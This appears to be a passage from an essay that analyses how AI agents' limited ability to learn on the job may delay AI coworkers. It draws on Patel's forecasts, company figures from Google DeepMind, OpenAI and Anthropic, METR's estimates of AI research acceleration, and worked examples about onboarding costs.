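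Patel argues that AI research should suit models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as prove conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can measure. He thinks much of the progress will come from persistently trying many ideas and connecting methods from neighbouring fields, which models already do very well.

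He also cites figures from the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel now expects researchers to solve on-the-job learning sooner, but improvement in models' ability to learn this way does not seem to have been among his reasons. Eleven days after the essay, in his reply to objections, he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He now thinks automated research could compress about six years of progress, as much as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, into a single year. At that speed, human-level continual learning, for which he had allowed 5 to 10 years, would take 10 to 20 months. He could therefore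 change his forecast this much without deciding that the problem was any easier.

### Why people still steer most code changes at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Some of that help may have been context the agent couldn't find out for itself, but the figure also covers other help, which may include correcting faulty reasoning or deciding what to build. Deciding what to build can also depend on context, such as knowing that another team plans to replace the same code next month.

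Experiments that gave agents the missing information suggest that missing context could explain anywhere from a small share to nearly all of the 88 percentage points. In the shopping and travel tasks of VitaBench 2.0, supplying the user's correct preferences removed only about 10–15% of the agents' shortfall, which would be roughly 9 to 13 points if Google's code were similar. In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, having all the facts from the start removed nearly all of the best model's failures. DeepMind could measure the share for Google's code by recording what people told the agent during a sample of changes, then running the agent again with that information from the start.

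Anthropic's figures suggest that improvement can be quick. The company's unwritten knowledge presumably didn't shrink much between February and August, so either Claude got better at finding it or working without it, or staff got better at supplying it. But Anthropic itself judges when Claude "leads" a piece of work, and few firms have as much reason to help an agent learn how they work.

### If every job has to wait

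Agents' limited ability to learn could delay AI coworkers in all jobs. On this view, an agent becomes a coworker only when it is both capable enough and able to learn a job. Under Patel's estimates from June 2025, agents would not be able to learn a job until 2032. A model that could do anyone's taxes in 2028 would still be only a very good tool, and better reasoning would make little difference until agents could also learn a job.

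The METR comparison somewhat supports this view. Skilled people spent more than an hour on tasks that took a maintainer five minutes, even though codebases are better documented than most workplaces.

But Patel's standard, learning as easily and quickly as a person, is higher than many employers need. In the break-even example, an agent that learned gradually made up for its set-up after 36 tasks. An agent could learn much more slowly than Marta's best employee and still be worth keeping. So some jobs will probably get AI coworkers before agents can learn as well as people, though many may first need something better than today's notes.

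### If only some jobs have to wait

Firms already give work to people who know little about them, such as freelance programmers and temporary staff. An agent that performs like a skilled newcomer could take on such work first, and METR's time horizon is a fairly good measure of progress towards this, at least in software. Jobs that rely on years of experience with the same customers and colleagues would come later. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which would fit this gradual spread.

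How often a job repeats may matter as much as how much tacit knowledge it requires. A busy support line handles 200 tasks in less than a day. Even if supervising an agent there took nearly as much effort as doing the work, the agent might make up for the effort of onboarding it sooner than an agent that learned well would on Marta's report.

But almost all jobs require some tacit knowledge, and an agent may not notice when it needs it. Suppose 90% of refund requests follow the written policy and 10% depend on customs like the one in Porto. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart can handle the 90% alone. Otherwise, someone has to check every request, and supervision stays near 1.8 hours. An agent that reliably noticed the unusual cases could start work in many more jobs, even if it never learned to handle them itself.

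### If AI research removes the limit

A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay by giving even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. The co-author argued that AI would first become superhuman at programming and then speed up research, so an invention expected in 2032 would arrive in 2028. In the scenario, continual learning starts clumsily, with developers retraining the model every week and later every day on data that includes its work on the job, until better methods replace this. Greenblatt, whose dates were close to Patel's, also thought that AI would probably automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

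For this to work, researchers need a way to measure learning. In his reply to objections, Patel proposes tests such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that defining a measure that a model can't game is most of the work. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, by next year, but doesn't expect full automation until 2040. If he is right, success at games may be a poor measure of the ability to learn a job, though beating a game is not the same as mastering it quickly.

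Researchers also disagree about whether faster research would produce models that learn differently. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. If better learning requires an idea that nobody has had, more experiments might not lead to it.

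The evidence on how much research has already sped up is mixed. DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

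If the pace of progress on learning had doubled in December 2025, Patel's 5 to 10 years would become 2.5 to 5, and human-level continual learning would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. At 1.1 times the old pace, it would arrive between mid-2030 and early 2035. But learning a job matters least on well-defined tasks, so even the doubling may not apply here. Some of the research may also be hard to speed up. Testing whether an agent understands a channel after six months as well as a human editor does requires either waiting six months or building a simulation that includes what the editor would have learned.

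Once an agent could learn this well, its copies could share what they learned. In June 2025 Patel expected this sharing to make AI dramatically more valuable, since one model would in effect be learning every job at once. By December he expected diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal from their work and the next thousand much less. Sharing would help most with what firms have in common, such as how to read a balance sheet. Copies at other firms couldn't learn that Porto enters its tickets late, so Marta's agent would still need some onboarding, though it might need to be told about the tickets only once.
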